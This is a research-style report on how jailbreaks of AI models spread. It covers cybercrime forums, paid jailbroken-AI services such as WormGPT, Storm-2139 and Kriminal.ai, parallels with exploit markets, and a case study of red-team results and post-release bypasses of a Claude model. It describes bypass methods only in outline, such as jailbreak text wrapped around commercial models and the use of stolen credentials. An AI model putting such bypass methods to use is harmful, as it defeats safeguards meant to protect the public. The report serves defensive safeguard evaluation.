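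The most recent account, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), reports that early successes with jailbreaking on cybercrime forums gave way to widespread frustration after late 2024. Users found it increasingly hard to find working methods, and most methods lasted only a few days or a week. In 2023, by contrast, one of the most effective jailbreaks circulated for more than 240 days. Discussion on the forums has since turned to established jailbreaks for open models that people run on their own computers. Developers can't patch those copies, but they are slower and generally much less capable.

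If these complaints are typical, developers now fix public jailbreaks quickly enough to make reusing them much less useful, at least against the leading models. But people with a jailbreak that still works have good reason to keep it private, as some Discord users were already urging in 2023. Forum complaints are therefore better evidence about openly shared jailbreaks than about the best ones.

Open sharing also lost one of its main venues in December 2025, when Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had more than 229,000 users (PiunikaWeb, 2025). The ban makes it harder for casual users to find a jailbreak to copy, but also for researchers and developers to see what people are sharing, especially if the regulars move to private groups.

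## Underground forums and the sale of jailbroken AI

Somebody first advertised a jailbroken AI service on HackForums, a large English-language hacking forum, in April 2023. Members had been swapping tutorials and selling attack tools there for about sixteen years. Most hobbyists on Reddit share jailbreaks for free, but criminal sellers can earn money from them, which gives them a reason to keep the jailbreaks working for customers who could never have found them on their own. Criminals also cheat one another, which makes them wary of sharing and buying.

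### How members learn and trade

HackForums has separate boards for beginners, tutorials, hacking tools, and buying and selling. *Characterizing Eve* (Pastrana, Hutchings and colleagues, 2018) calls some of its members "teachers" because they post tutorials on attack tools and sometimes run a help desk for readers.

Buyers can't take a dishonest seller to court, so criminal markets have their own protections. Members give one another positive or negative reputation votes. In an escrow sale, a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. Moderators remove people who break the forum's rules, and HackForums has a board for disputed deals. Figures in Hughes and Hutchings's *Digital Drift and the Evolution of a Large Cybercrime Forum* place that board among the ten that members who joined in 2019 used most three to six months after joining.

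These protections often fail. When Pastrana and colleagues searched for the people behind well-known attack tools, they had to discard some accounts that only pretended to own a tool and others that distributed infected copies to break into other members' computers. Reputation has also become easier to fake. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* describes members who post long AI-written explainers to look knowledgeable.

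Few forum members stay for long. Hughes and Hutchings of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre studied posts by about 640,000 members from 2007 to 2020 and found that 94 percent were active for less than twelve months in total. Of those who joined in 2009, 37 percent were still posting a year later, the highest share for any year, compared with 10 percent of those who joined in 2019.

Members who stayed tended to move towards business. Since 2011, members active for at least a year have most often made their last post in the marketplace, while those who left sooner have usually made theirs on a hacking board. Hughes and Hutchings measured where members posted, which is only a rough guide to how skilled they became. Some members who seem to have left may also have kept reading without posting.

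Pastrana and colleagues looked for forum members with links to crimes, such as distributing malware or selling attacks on websites, and found 113 among 572,000 accounts. That is about one in 5,000, but the true share must be higher, because they built the list by hand from news of arrests, a security company's tips and advertisements for popular tools. Most of the 113 were closely connected and on good terms. Part of that closeness comes from the method, since the researchers found 22 of them by checking the contacts of people already on the list.

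If jailbreaking follows the same pattern, a very large forum may have only a few hundred members who can find a new jailbreak. They would matter mainly through what they sold or taught to everyone else.

### The first jailbroken services

In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of this trade. "Malla" is their name for a malicious application built on a language model. They searched 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, up to October 2023, and found 14 such services from 11 vendors. They also found 198 free ones on Poe and FlowGPT, websites where anyone can publish a chatbot.

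Lin and colleagues found that every paid service whose model they could identify ran on a model someone else had built. Some sellers had added a jailbreak to an OpenAI model, while others used older or freely available models with few restrictions. Prices ranged from about $5 to $199 a month and were a poor indicator of quality. The table shows how often five of the services produced code that at least compiled when the researchers asked for malicious software.

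| Service | Price | Requests that produced code that compiled |
|---|---|---|
| Evil-GPT | $10 | 57% |
| EscapeGPT | $65 a month | 67% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 5% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 22% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | 52% |

Even code that compiled was often useless. Lin and colleagues ran 22 programs meant to exploit two software flaws, and none worked. They also showed phishing emails to 83 people, who recognised 78 percent of those written by the services and 69 percent of those that criminals had written without AI. Models have improved enormously since 2023, so these results are not a guide to what a buyer would get now.

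Lin and colleagues calculated from payments to WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses that the service, the best known of its kind, took in at least $28,325 in less than two months. But when they paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT themselves, they never received access to any of them. WormGPT's income is therefore evidence that people wanted such a tool, but not of how many buyers received one.

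The free chatbots are better evidence that one person's work can reach many others. The 73 on FlowGPT came from 54 accounts, and the site recorded an average of about 10,600 uses per chatbot, or about 770,000 in total. Their makers rarely copied one another word for word. Lin and colleagues recovered 179 different jailbreak prompts from 197 of the free chatbots on the two sites, though many may have been variants of one another. Prompts were hard to keep secret. Fifty-five makers had hidden theirs, and the researchers got all but one of those chatbots to reveal its instructions.

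Only four of the nine paid services that Lin and colleagues obtained still worked in March 2024. Three of the others had failed because OpenAI retired the models they depended on. By contrast, 150 of the 198 free chatbots were still available months after the researchers reported them to the two websites.

### Storm-2139

In December 2024 Microsoft filed a civil suit against ten unidentified people, accusing them of selling illicit access to its AI services. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the network Storm-2139 and divides its members into creators, providers and users. Microsoft alleges that creators wrote tools for getting past safeguards, and that providers adapted these tools and sold them, often at several levels of price and service. Users allegedly then made the forbidden content, much of it sexual images of celebrities who had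 not consented.

The network got into the services with login credentials that Microsoft's customers had accidentally exposed online. This makes account bans less effective, because closing a stolen account hurts its real owner while the seller switches to another set of credentials. Buyers didn't need their own accounts or any skill at jailbreaking, since the providers supplied detailed instructions.

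A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the network relied on. Members then began guessing at one another's real names, and several suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame somebody else. The writer of one message claimed that a single access service had more than 3,500 users. The writer was accusing someone else and had an obvious motive to exaggerate, but even a tenth of that number would mean a few skilled people were serving hundreds of others.

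The quarrels show how little the members trusted one another. Microsoft also presents them as proof that legal action works, but its account appeared within two months of the case becoming public, too soon to know whether the users stopped or found another seller.

### Kriminal.ai

Sellers kept using other companies' models. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes a tool that appeared on BreachForums, a criminal marketplace, in February 2025. The tool was xAI's Grok model with added instructions to ignore its safeguards.

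In August 2026 the security company ThreatDown analyzed Kriminal.ai, a more polished product of the same kind. It is an ordinary website that Google indexes, with a free tier and four subscriptions costing $12.99 to $99 a month. The site promises answers with "no filters, no guardrails", and its operators deny in an advertisement on a cybercrime network that it is a jailbreak wrapped around another company's model. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* concludes that it is. The operators pay for access to commercial models, add a block of jailbreak text to every request and resell the answers.

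There is good evidence that the service runs on Grok. The website's code lists Grok as the main model, and the chatbot identified itself as Grok when the researchers asked what it was. However, the code lists versions of Grok 3, while the chatbot called itself Grok 4. The code also lists Anthropic's Claude for long documents, but SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) notes that nothing else supports this and that the code does not show how the operators obtained access.

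The seller's figures suggest that Kriminal is a small business, though ThreatDown describes it as one of the most popular tools in the criminal market. The site claimed 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, an average of eight per user. At the advertised price of ten cents a message, those messages would have cost $1,840 in total. ThreatDown identified the suppliers but did not test whether Kriminal's answers would help anyone commit a crime.

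ThreatDown also argues that services like this are hard to shut down because the hosting company, the payment processor and the model's developer each see only their own part. That seems too pessimistic about the developer, which can read the requests. A reseller attaches the same block of text to many customers' requests and sends them through its own accounts, so a developer that learned to recognise the text could cut off all of those customers at once. The operators would then need a new jailbreak, or at least new wording.

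### What forum members do with AI

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* is the most thorough and most sceptical study of AI on criminal forums. Researchers at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde collected 97,895 discussion threads from November 2022 to December 2025 and closely analysed about 3,200 of them. They later extended the collection to July 2026.

Researchers found plenty of interest in "dark AI", the AI products offered on underground forums for use in crime, but no significant evidence that anyone had used it successfully, either to learn hacking or to build working tools. Most of the discussion was requests for free access, speculation and complaints. People who said they had made one well-known service announced that they were closing it and admitted that anyone could get the same or better results from ChatGPT with a familiar jailbreak.

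On this account, the trade looks bigger than it is because sellers can attract customers by exaggerating it, and security companies have an incentive to present a few experiments as a major threat. Some reports from 2026 need reading with these incentives in mind. For example, *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) describes how sellers market a service but does not show what the service can do. Fraud also makes the size of the trade harder to judge. Since January 2026, the Cambridge-led team has seen a marked rise in scams, many of them offering fake access to Claude.

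The team also argues that most offenders have little use for a jailbroken model. They can already buy or download scripts that work, and writing code seldom held them back. Running a criminal business takes a lot of dull administration, and newcomers join forums for company and status as well as knowledge. From early 2026 members adopted Claude widely, but mostly for ordinary programming that requires no jailbreak, and beginners complained that they still needed expertise to get anything useful from it. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) similarly finds that criminals use AI mainly to speed up routine tasks and have been slower than expected to adopt autonomous hacking systems.

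The same study attributes some of this to safeguards. It argues that even safeguards people can get around add enough trouble and expense to stop criminals from building large operations on a model. It also argues that academics, security companies and governments discover nearly all new classes of attack, which criminals then adapt. If that holds for jailbreaks, forums are better at reusing techniques than at finding them, and a red team that keeps up with published research would already know much of what forum members know.

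Part of the team's argument is that if AI were giving criminals a real advantage, guides and services based on it would have appeared on the forums, as they did for earlier tools. But the study covers only forums that anyone can join, and the team acknowledges that invitation-only groups and people who communicate privately may behave differently. The study also discusses Anthropic's 2025 report that spies used its coding assistant to automate attacks. Those spies would have no reason to post on such a forum.

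There are some signs that the missing market exists. The security company Sophos has seen self-described experienced users share prompt templates, workflows and lessons from experiments, but the Cambridge-led team found very little sharing of prompts apart from jailbreaks. Sophos gives examples rather than counts, so both could be right if such sharing happens but is rare. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking developer built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models.

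Sellers seem to find the newest models harder to jailbreak. In mid-June 2026, about a week after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) reported offers on Telegram of jailbreaks for older Claude models, but none for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. However, a week is a short time, and one seller claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, though such a claim is easy to make. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, describes a subscription service called Luciferus that can generate malware. If customers will pay for an alternative to jailbreaking the leading models, jailbreaking them has probably become inconvenient.

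### One seller, many buyers

The sceptics argue persuasively that the average forum member has little skill, soon leaves and may well lose money to a scam, but this matters less if one competent seller can do the difficult part for everyone. This has already happened in cybercrime. When attack tools were hard to use, sellers found it more profitable to run them for customers, who then didn't need the skill themselves. Pastrana and colleagues note that schoolchildren now commonly hire services that knock other people off the internet.

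WormGPT's income averaged about $3,700 a week, enough to pay for 37 hours of skilled labour at $100 an hour. If developers fix each jailbreak after a week, as recent complaints on the forums suggest, a seller with that income could stay in business as long as finding a replacement took less than 37 hours, ignoring the cost of running the model. AISI's experts recently needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, though they are probably much better at it than most criminals. If a replacement took several hundred hours, or each one lasted only a day, the seller would fail.

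A session test that measures how long an expert takes to find a jailbreak therefore measures the seller's effort. The buyer pays a subscription and risks being cheated. The seller's effort and the buyer's price are connected, and the Cambridge-led team suggests tracking prices as a sign of how well safeguards work. Its example is a service that charged $1 for each fake nude image in 2023, when the leading image generators would not make them. Advertised prices alone would be misleading, because the services in the *Malla* study charged almost at random and some delivered nothing, so a developer would have to buy the products and test them.

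This kind of market encourages people to reuse finished jailbreaks much more than to pool unfinished work. Sellers profit from a finished jailbreak and have a strong incentive to hide an unfinished one from competitors. Creators and providers within a small group such as Storm-2139 may well share unfinished work, but outsiders rarely see it.

These sellers also need many customers. The services described here offer help with hacking, fraud or sexual images, which thousands of people want. Far fewer want help with a biological weapon, probably too few to support a specialist seller. Someone who does might still benefit from a jailbreak developed for hackers, provided it also got past the classifiers that screen for biology.

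## Exploit markets and the reuse of malware

The trade in jailbroken AI is only a few years old, and its sellers reveal little about their methods. Criminals have been selling exploits, code that uses a software flaw to take control of a computer, for much longer. Researchers have measured what exploits cost, how quickly they reach the market and how long attackers keep using them. These figures help show how far a single discovery can spread, although jailbreaks differ from exploits in several important ways.

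### From a flaw to a rented service

In the early 2010s, criminals infected many computers through "drive-by downloads". A victim visited an ordinary website that had been hacked, and the site silently redirected the browser to a server the attackers controlled. Software on that server, called an exploit kit, checked the victim's browser, plug-ins and operating system and picked an exploit to match. If the exploit worked, it installed malware. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) describes how different people came to specialise in different parts of this process.

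| Who | Job | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Kit author | Bundles exploits, updates them and may run the server | Charges from $50 for an hour to $500 for a month |
| Traffic supplier | Sends visitors to the kit | Earns roughly $1 to $3 per thousand visits |
| Install service | Buys traffic, runs a kit and installs clients' malware | Charges clients for installations |
| Client | Supplies the malware | Profits from stolen data, spam or fake antivirus software |

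The rental prices are for Blackhole, the most popular kit of the time. A licence to run it on your own server cost about $1,500, according to Dunham and Hartman. People who rented a Blackhole server didn't need to find a flaw, write an exploit or know which exploit suited which victim, but they still had to attract victims and choose the malware. Clients of an install service only had to supply a malware file, and they could buy a toolkit to make one.

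Grier and colleagues traced about 77,000 malicious web addresses. Of the websites where victims started, 47 percent led to a recognisable exploit kit, including 28 percent that led to Blackhole. The true shares may be higher, because another 49 percent led directly to a malware file that the researchers could not link to any kit. Defenders constantly pressured the kits' operators, and the web addresses that hosted exploits lasted a median of only 2.5 hours. The business survived because attackers could quickly point the hacked websites to a new address.

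Exploit kit authors did little of the original research. Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013) reports an analysis of 18 exploits from the 20 leading kits. The crucial code in every exploit came from a security researcher's release, a security company's blog post or an earlier espionage attack. This supports the Cambridge-led team's view that criminals mostly adapt techniques that others discovered.

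The most successful kit authors could also buy exclusive exploits. Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (2013) describes how Blackhole's author used the kit's rental income to buy custom exploits for a second, much more expensive kit available to fewer customers. Defenders who studied only Blackhole would have missed those exploits.

Exploit kits are strong evidence that reuse is powerful, but weak evidence for pooling. The exploits in a kit are usually alternatives for different victims, so each works without the others, whereas the four-step jailbreak described earlier needs every step. Some attacks do combine flaws. Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran's nuclear programme, relied on four previously unpatched flaws in Microsoft software. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) observe in *Taking Stock* that an intelligence agency probably has the skill to turn several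 weak flaws into a working attack, while less capable groups may have to wait for a flaw they can use immediately. If jailbreaking is similar, a small, organised team is more likely than an open forum to assemble a jailbreak from parts.

### Prices and delays in a Russian market

Some of the best figures on this trade come from a Russian forum that took about six months to infiltrate. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, calls the forum RuMarket and analyses its advertisements from 2010 to 2017. They offered 89 exploits for 57 flaws, all of which were listed in a public database. Allodi left out zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker has not yet patched, because the forum did not specialise in them.

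Exploits cost between about $150 and $8,000 each, and the most expensive were for Microsoft products. These prices were similar to or higher than the rewards companies paid for reports of flaws. Exploit kits rented for $150 to $2,000 and contained a median of seven exploits. Kit rentals became cheaper over the period while malware packages became more expensive, though there were only six products of each kind.

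New exploits reached the forum slowly. An exploit sold on its own typically appeared 75 days after the flaw became public, and a new one in a kit took 294 days. These delays shrank by about 30 percent a year. For any one company's software, the median gap between new exploits was about six months. Sellers were quicker to repackage old exploits. Of the 83 exploits with usable dates, 28 were re-releases, and three-quarters of those appeared within six months of the original. Some exploits first sold on their own later appeared in kits, and Allodi suggests that kit authors were selecting the most reliable.

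Allodi also checked which exploits attackers went on to use. The security company Symantec had detected attacks on the flaws behind 66 of the 78 exploits that had been on sale for at least a year. In Allodi's statistical model, doubling the number of replies to an advertisement roughly doubled the odds of later attacks, and doubling the price roughly halved them. Only 12 exploits had no detected attacks, so these estimates are imprecise. An advertisement may also attract replies because the exploit already works well. Still, the estimates support the Cambridge-led team's suggestion of tracking the prices of jailbroken services.

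### Why attackers keep old exploits

In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue that attackers who don't care whom they infect will leave many serious flaws unexploited, although companies often assume that attackers will eventually exploit every one. Writing a new exploit takes a lot of work however many computers it reaches, and the attacker gains only the computers that existing exploits can't reach. If an attacker can already break into 300,000 computers running one version of a program, a second exploit for that version adds almost nothing. An exploit for a different version that reaches another 200,000 may be worth writing. The attacker can therefore wait until patches have made the old exploit unprofitable before writing a new one.

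Allodi and colleagues tested this idea on Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers, tracked for up to three years. They compared pairs of attacks on similar computers. The second attack was more likely to use a different flaw than the same one only after about 800 days. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about a fifth used the same flaw. An earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), estimated that an exploit lasts two years before a new one replaces it.

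The main exception to attackers sticking with one exploit per software version was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, both of which they used heavily. The published code for one exploit was essentially a rearrangement of the code for the other, with different variable names, so the second took almost no work to make. Attackers have no reason to stick with one exploit when making another is that easy.

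Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that new exploits may be rare because very few people have the skill to write them, and not because attackers are lazy. They think this is less likely because many sellers compete in underground markets, but they could not observe the people who write exploits. Their data also come from one company's customers, and the attacks recorded cannot be linked to individual attackers.

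Attackers can switch suddenly to a new exploit when somebody makes it easy to use. *Office bugs on the rise* (2018) found that 96 percent of attacks through Microsoft Office documents in the first three months of 2018 used flaws no more than a year old, whereas older exploits had dominated in previous years. The researchers attribute the change to a new generation of exploit builders, programs that let customers produce infected documents without writing the exploit. They also report that sophisticated groups experimented with an exploit before builders appeared and ordinary criminals adopted it in large numbers. The findings are compatible with the lazy-attacker theory, since a builder removes most of the effort of switching.

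Allodi (2018) notes that attackers with a particular victim in mind choose exploits to suit the target instead of relying on a fixed set. A person who wants one especially capable model to help with a weapon is more like this kind of attacker than like a criminal looking for any computer to infect. Evidence that mass attackers are lazy therefore gives little reassurance about the most dangerous users.

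### Mirai and the release of source code

Copying became even easier when the creator of the Mirai malware released its source code for free on HackForums at the end of September 2016. Mirai took over internet-connected cameras, home routers and similar devices by trying common factory-set passwords, then used them to flood websites with traffic. About three weeks after the release, attackers used Mirai-infected devices against Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and other services unreachable for many people.

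In November 2016, attackers using a modified version of Mirai tried to infect routers through a flaw in their remote-management system, disrupting the internet connections of about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers. The attackers built on a discovery as well as reusing it, because they kept most of a working program and added a new way in. But Mirai was already a complete attack tool when its author released it, so its history provides little evidence about whether strangers can combine pieces that achieve nothing separately.

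### How long secret flaws last

Most of these exploits used flaws that defenders already knew about. A secret flaw is more dangerous, and its value to an attacker depends on how soon somebody else finds it. Two studies from 2017 reached very different conclusions about how soon that happens.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, draws on a private group of skilled researchers' records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. An exploit and the flaw behind it lasted an average of 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The group took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit after finding a usable flaw.

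In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the group's secret flaws. Over 90 days the figure was below 1 percent, and over the whole 14 years it was 40 percent. No feature of a flaw reliably predicted how long it would last, although the sample may have been too small to reveal one.

Herr and colleagues studied serious flaws reported to software makers. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two independent parties reported it, one of which could be the maker's own security team.

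| Software | Serious flaws | Share that a second party also reported |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 12.7% |

The studies differ more than the headline figures of 12.7 and 5.7 percent suggest. A second party reported 6.9 percent of the Chrome flaws within a month of the first report, while outsiders disclosed less than 1 percent of the flaws in the RAND data within three months.

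Much of the difference probably comes from who was searching. Ablon and Bogart point out that private exploit developers may look for different flaws, and use different techniques, than people who report flaws publicly do. Automated testing tends to find different flaws than experts find by hand. Many people who report flaws in Chrome or Android use similar tools on the same popular software, which makes duplicates more likely. A group that wants its exploits to last also has good reason to avoid flaws that such tools would find.

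The studies also measured different events. Ablon and Bogart counted a secret flaw as rediscovered only when somebody disclosed it, so they would have missed a rival who found it and kept quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this criticism and describes their sample as small and possibly unusual. Herr and colleagues also missed anyone who kept a flaw secret, and they could count duplicates only until a patch came out, after which people have little reason to report the flaw again. Their OpenSSL figure is especially doubtful because the project's records credit only one discoverer of Heartbleed, a famous flaw that two parties found within days of each other.

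Small decisions about counting can also change the results. The first version of Herr and colleagues' paper included Chrome duplicates that Google's own testing software had generated. Removing these and checking the other records by hand lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each. The RAND figure for longevity is also open to dispute. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an executive at Exodus, which supplies zero-days, said the average was closer to one year.

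Rediscovery rates indicate how much a developer achieves by fixing the jailbreaks its red team finds. Suppose a red team and a group of outsiders each find 40 jailbreaks, and five are the same. Fixing all 40 of the red team's finds would leave the outsiders with 35, unless the fixes also blocked related methods. The overlap also suggests how many jailbreaks exist. If both groups searched independently and every jailbreak were equally easy to find, the total would be about 40 × 40 ÷ 5, or 320. Since some are easier to find than others, the real total would probably be higher.

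Hobbyists using familiar tricks are likely to find many of the same jailbreaks, as with the Chrome and Android flaws. The RAND sample is a better guide to how often others will find the same jailbreaks as a skilled private group. A red team could therefore find most of the jailbreaks that a public forum will find and still miss most of those that such a group knows.

### Do jailbreaks behave like exploits?

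A jailbreak written for one product can also work on unrelated ones. Software exploits usually work on only one program, and often only on certain versions, so exploit kits contain several. Even so, reports suggested that the Blackhole kit infected only 9 to 14 percent of the visitors it received. In Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest, by contrast, attacks that had broken the best-protected model often worked on every other model. This favours attackers, because one company's fix doesn't protect other companies' products unless it shares what it has learned. The advantage is smaller for attacks developed on weak models, which may fail against stronger ones.

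Central patching gives defenders their largest advantage. A software company can release a patch, but its customers have to install it. Allodi and colleagues cite evidence that it can take more than six months for users to patch 90 percent of vulnerable systems. If users patched a constant share of the remaining vulnerable systems each day and reached 90 percent at six months, half the systems would still be vulnerable after 55 days. Makers also release updates at different intervals. A later RAND report gives averages of 20 days between minor updates for mobile phones and 178 days for industrial control systems.

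An AI company that runs its own model can change the safeguards for every user at once, though it can't do this for models that people download and run themselves. Most of the trade on RuMarket would have been impossible if patches had reached everyone at once, because it depended on people who had not installed a patch for a known flaw. Using one exploit for years also depends on slow patching.

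Fast patching does not stop an attacker who can replace a jailbreak quickly. If each jailbreak lasts a week and finding the next one takes a day, the attacker has a working method seven days out of eight, compared with a quarter of the time if finding the next one takes three weeks. Keeping a few jailbreaks in reserve would shorten the gaps, although one update to a model might disable them all.

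The effect of faster patching depends on why new exploits are scarce. If attackers are avoiding unnecessary work, faster patching will push them to search harder, but if only a few people have the skill to find exploits, it may use up what they can produce. Forum users have complained since late 2024 that working jailbreaks are hard to find, which fits the second explanation somewhat better, although skilled people may have kept theirs private.

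Attackers have an advantage because variants are easy to make. Criminals already hide malware from antivirus software by automatically changing its appearance, which takes minutes. A patch that removes the underlying flaw stops all the disguised copies. Jailbreaks are harder to fix fully, because the weakness lies in how a model interprets language and a safeguard may recognise only some of the wordings that exploit it. Rewording a jailbreak is easy but may not work; in Shen and colleagues' tests, it revived some old jailbreaks but not most.

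Defenders can observe failed jailbreaks more easily than failed exploits. An exploit writer can download a browser and attack it in private for weeks without its maker knowing. A person attacking a hosted model has to send every attempt to the developer, which gives the developer many chances to notice. Attackers can reduce this exposure by spreading attempts over stolen accounts, as Storm-2139's methods would allow, or by practising first on a downloadable model, though practice helps only if the method transfers to the hosted one. The developer also has to recognise an attack among a huge number of ordinary conversations and act before it succeeds.

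Jailbreakers also usually have a harder time checking their results than exploit developers do. An exploit developer can see whether the exploit gives them control of a test computer. On RuMarket, buyers could also look up the flaw's number in a public database to see whether a seller's description was plausible. Checking instructions for growing a pathogen may take laboratory work. The difficulty of checking makes it harder to know which partial discoveries are worth sharing, and easier for sellers to cheat their customers.

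That protection is much weaker for hacking, because an attacker can run the code a model writes and ask it to correct the errors. The history of exploit markets is therefore a better guide to how jailbreaks will spread for hacking than for biological misuse, where few people want the product and even fewer can test it.

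## What happened to tested safeguards after release

A more direct way to judge red-team tests is to compare their results with what happened to the same model after release. Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case. Anthropic published its test results, and an outsider claimed a jailbreak almost immediately. Three days after release, a US government order prompted by a different bypass took the model off the market. The case shows a lot about what a clean test result means but less about crowds of attackers, because the bypass that prompted the order came from a corporate research team.

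### What the tests of Fable 5 found

Anthropic built most of its tests around hacking tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or writing ransomware. It chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failed task would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of ability. It expected the safeguards to survive several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to be unbreakable.

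| Tester | Effort | Target | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | 100,000 attempts, about 1,000 hours | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | Fable 5 | None |
| Trajectory Labs | About ten days on two methods | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | An exploit for Firefox and some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | None |
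| Anthropic's attacking program | Up to 400 turns per run | Fable 5 | 5% of short tasks |
| AISI | A few hours, then about two days | Fable 5's final safeguards | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |

Much of the outside testing used Opus 4.8 as a stand-in for Fable 5. The safeguards include a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and a probe trained on one model is not identical to one trained on the other. The bounty's participants also lacked direct programming access, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own attacking program could rewind, as a real attacker could.

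According to ITPro, Anthropic stressed at launch that its bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the total for all testers at "thousands of hours", also without one. If that means 3,000 hours, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours of testing.

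AISI's result also shows that whether a jailbreak counts as universal depends on the definition. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to individual questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack with software tools, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long attack. Anthropic counts a hacking jailbreak as universal only if it unlocks most or all hacking tasks, including long ones. AISI's first jailbreak might have qualified under a definition based on answering questions, like the one in Anthropic's 2025 contests. AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

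### Two bypasses and a government order

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Soon afterwards, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, claimed on X to have "liberated" it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny described using several cooperating agents to prompt the model, and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

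Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said Pliny had gotten past the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses. It added that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

The distinction is fair, but Anthropic was judging its own product, and nobody else could repeat the attack from the screenshots. The dispute over which model had answered is also understandable, because Fable usually passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting. Pliny may have sincerely believed that answers from Opus came from Fable.

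At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

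The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to Anthropic, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

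The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that, before lifting the order, the government had let some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again.

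### How serious was Amazon's bypass?

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. Its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance that a harmful one gets through. A minor jailbreak only gets answers to these probably harmless requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them. At the end of June, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 to be minor.

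Anthropic's main evidence is that weaker models could do the same work. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. An attacker could therefore already have obtained the help in these particular answers elsewhere.

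That is good evidence about the answers but weaker evidence about the technique. Amazon's researchers may have used code whose flaws were easy to find. If the code had contained subtler flaws, the same request might have led Fable 5 to vulnerabilities that no weaker model could find, and Anthropic intends to block that kind of help. A better test would use Amazon's technique on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models cannot. Anthropic's account of its investigation does not include such a test.

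The bypass hardly shows that the earlier red-teaming failed. Testers had already found jailbreaks for individual tasks, and AISI had obtained answers about vulnerabilities within hours, so readers of the published results had every reason to expect something like Amazon's finding. The headline result was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but government officials seem to have had a broader concern, which was whether people could get the model to do hacking work that its safeguards were supposed to block. The tests had already shown that this was possible.

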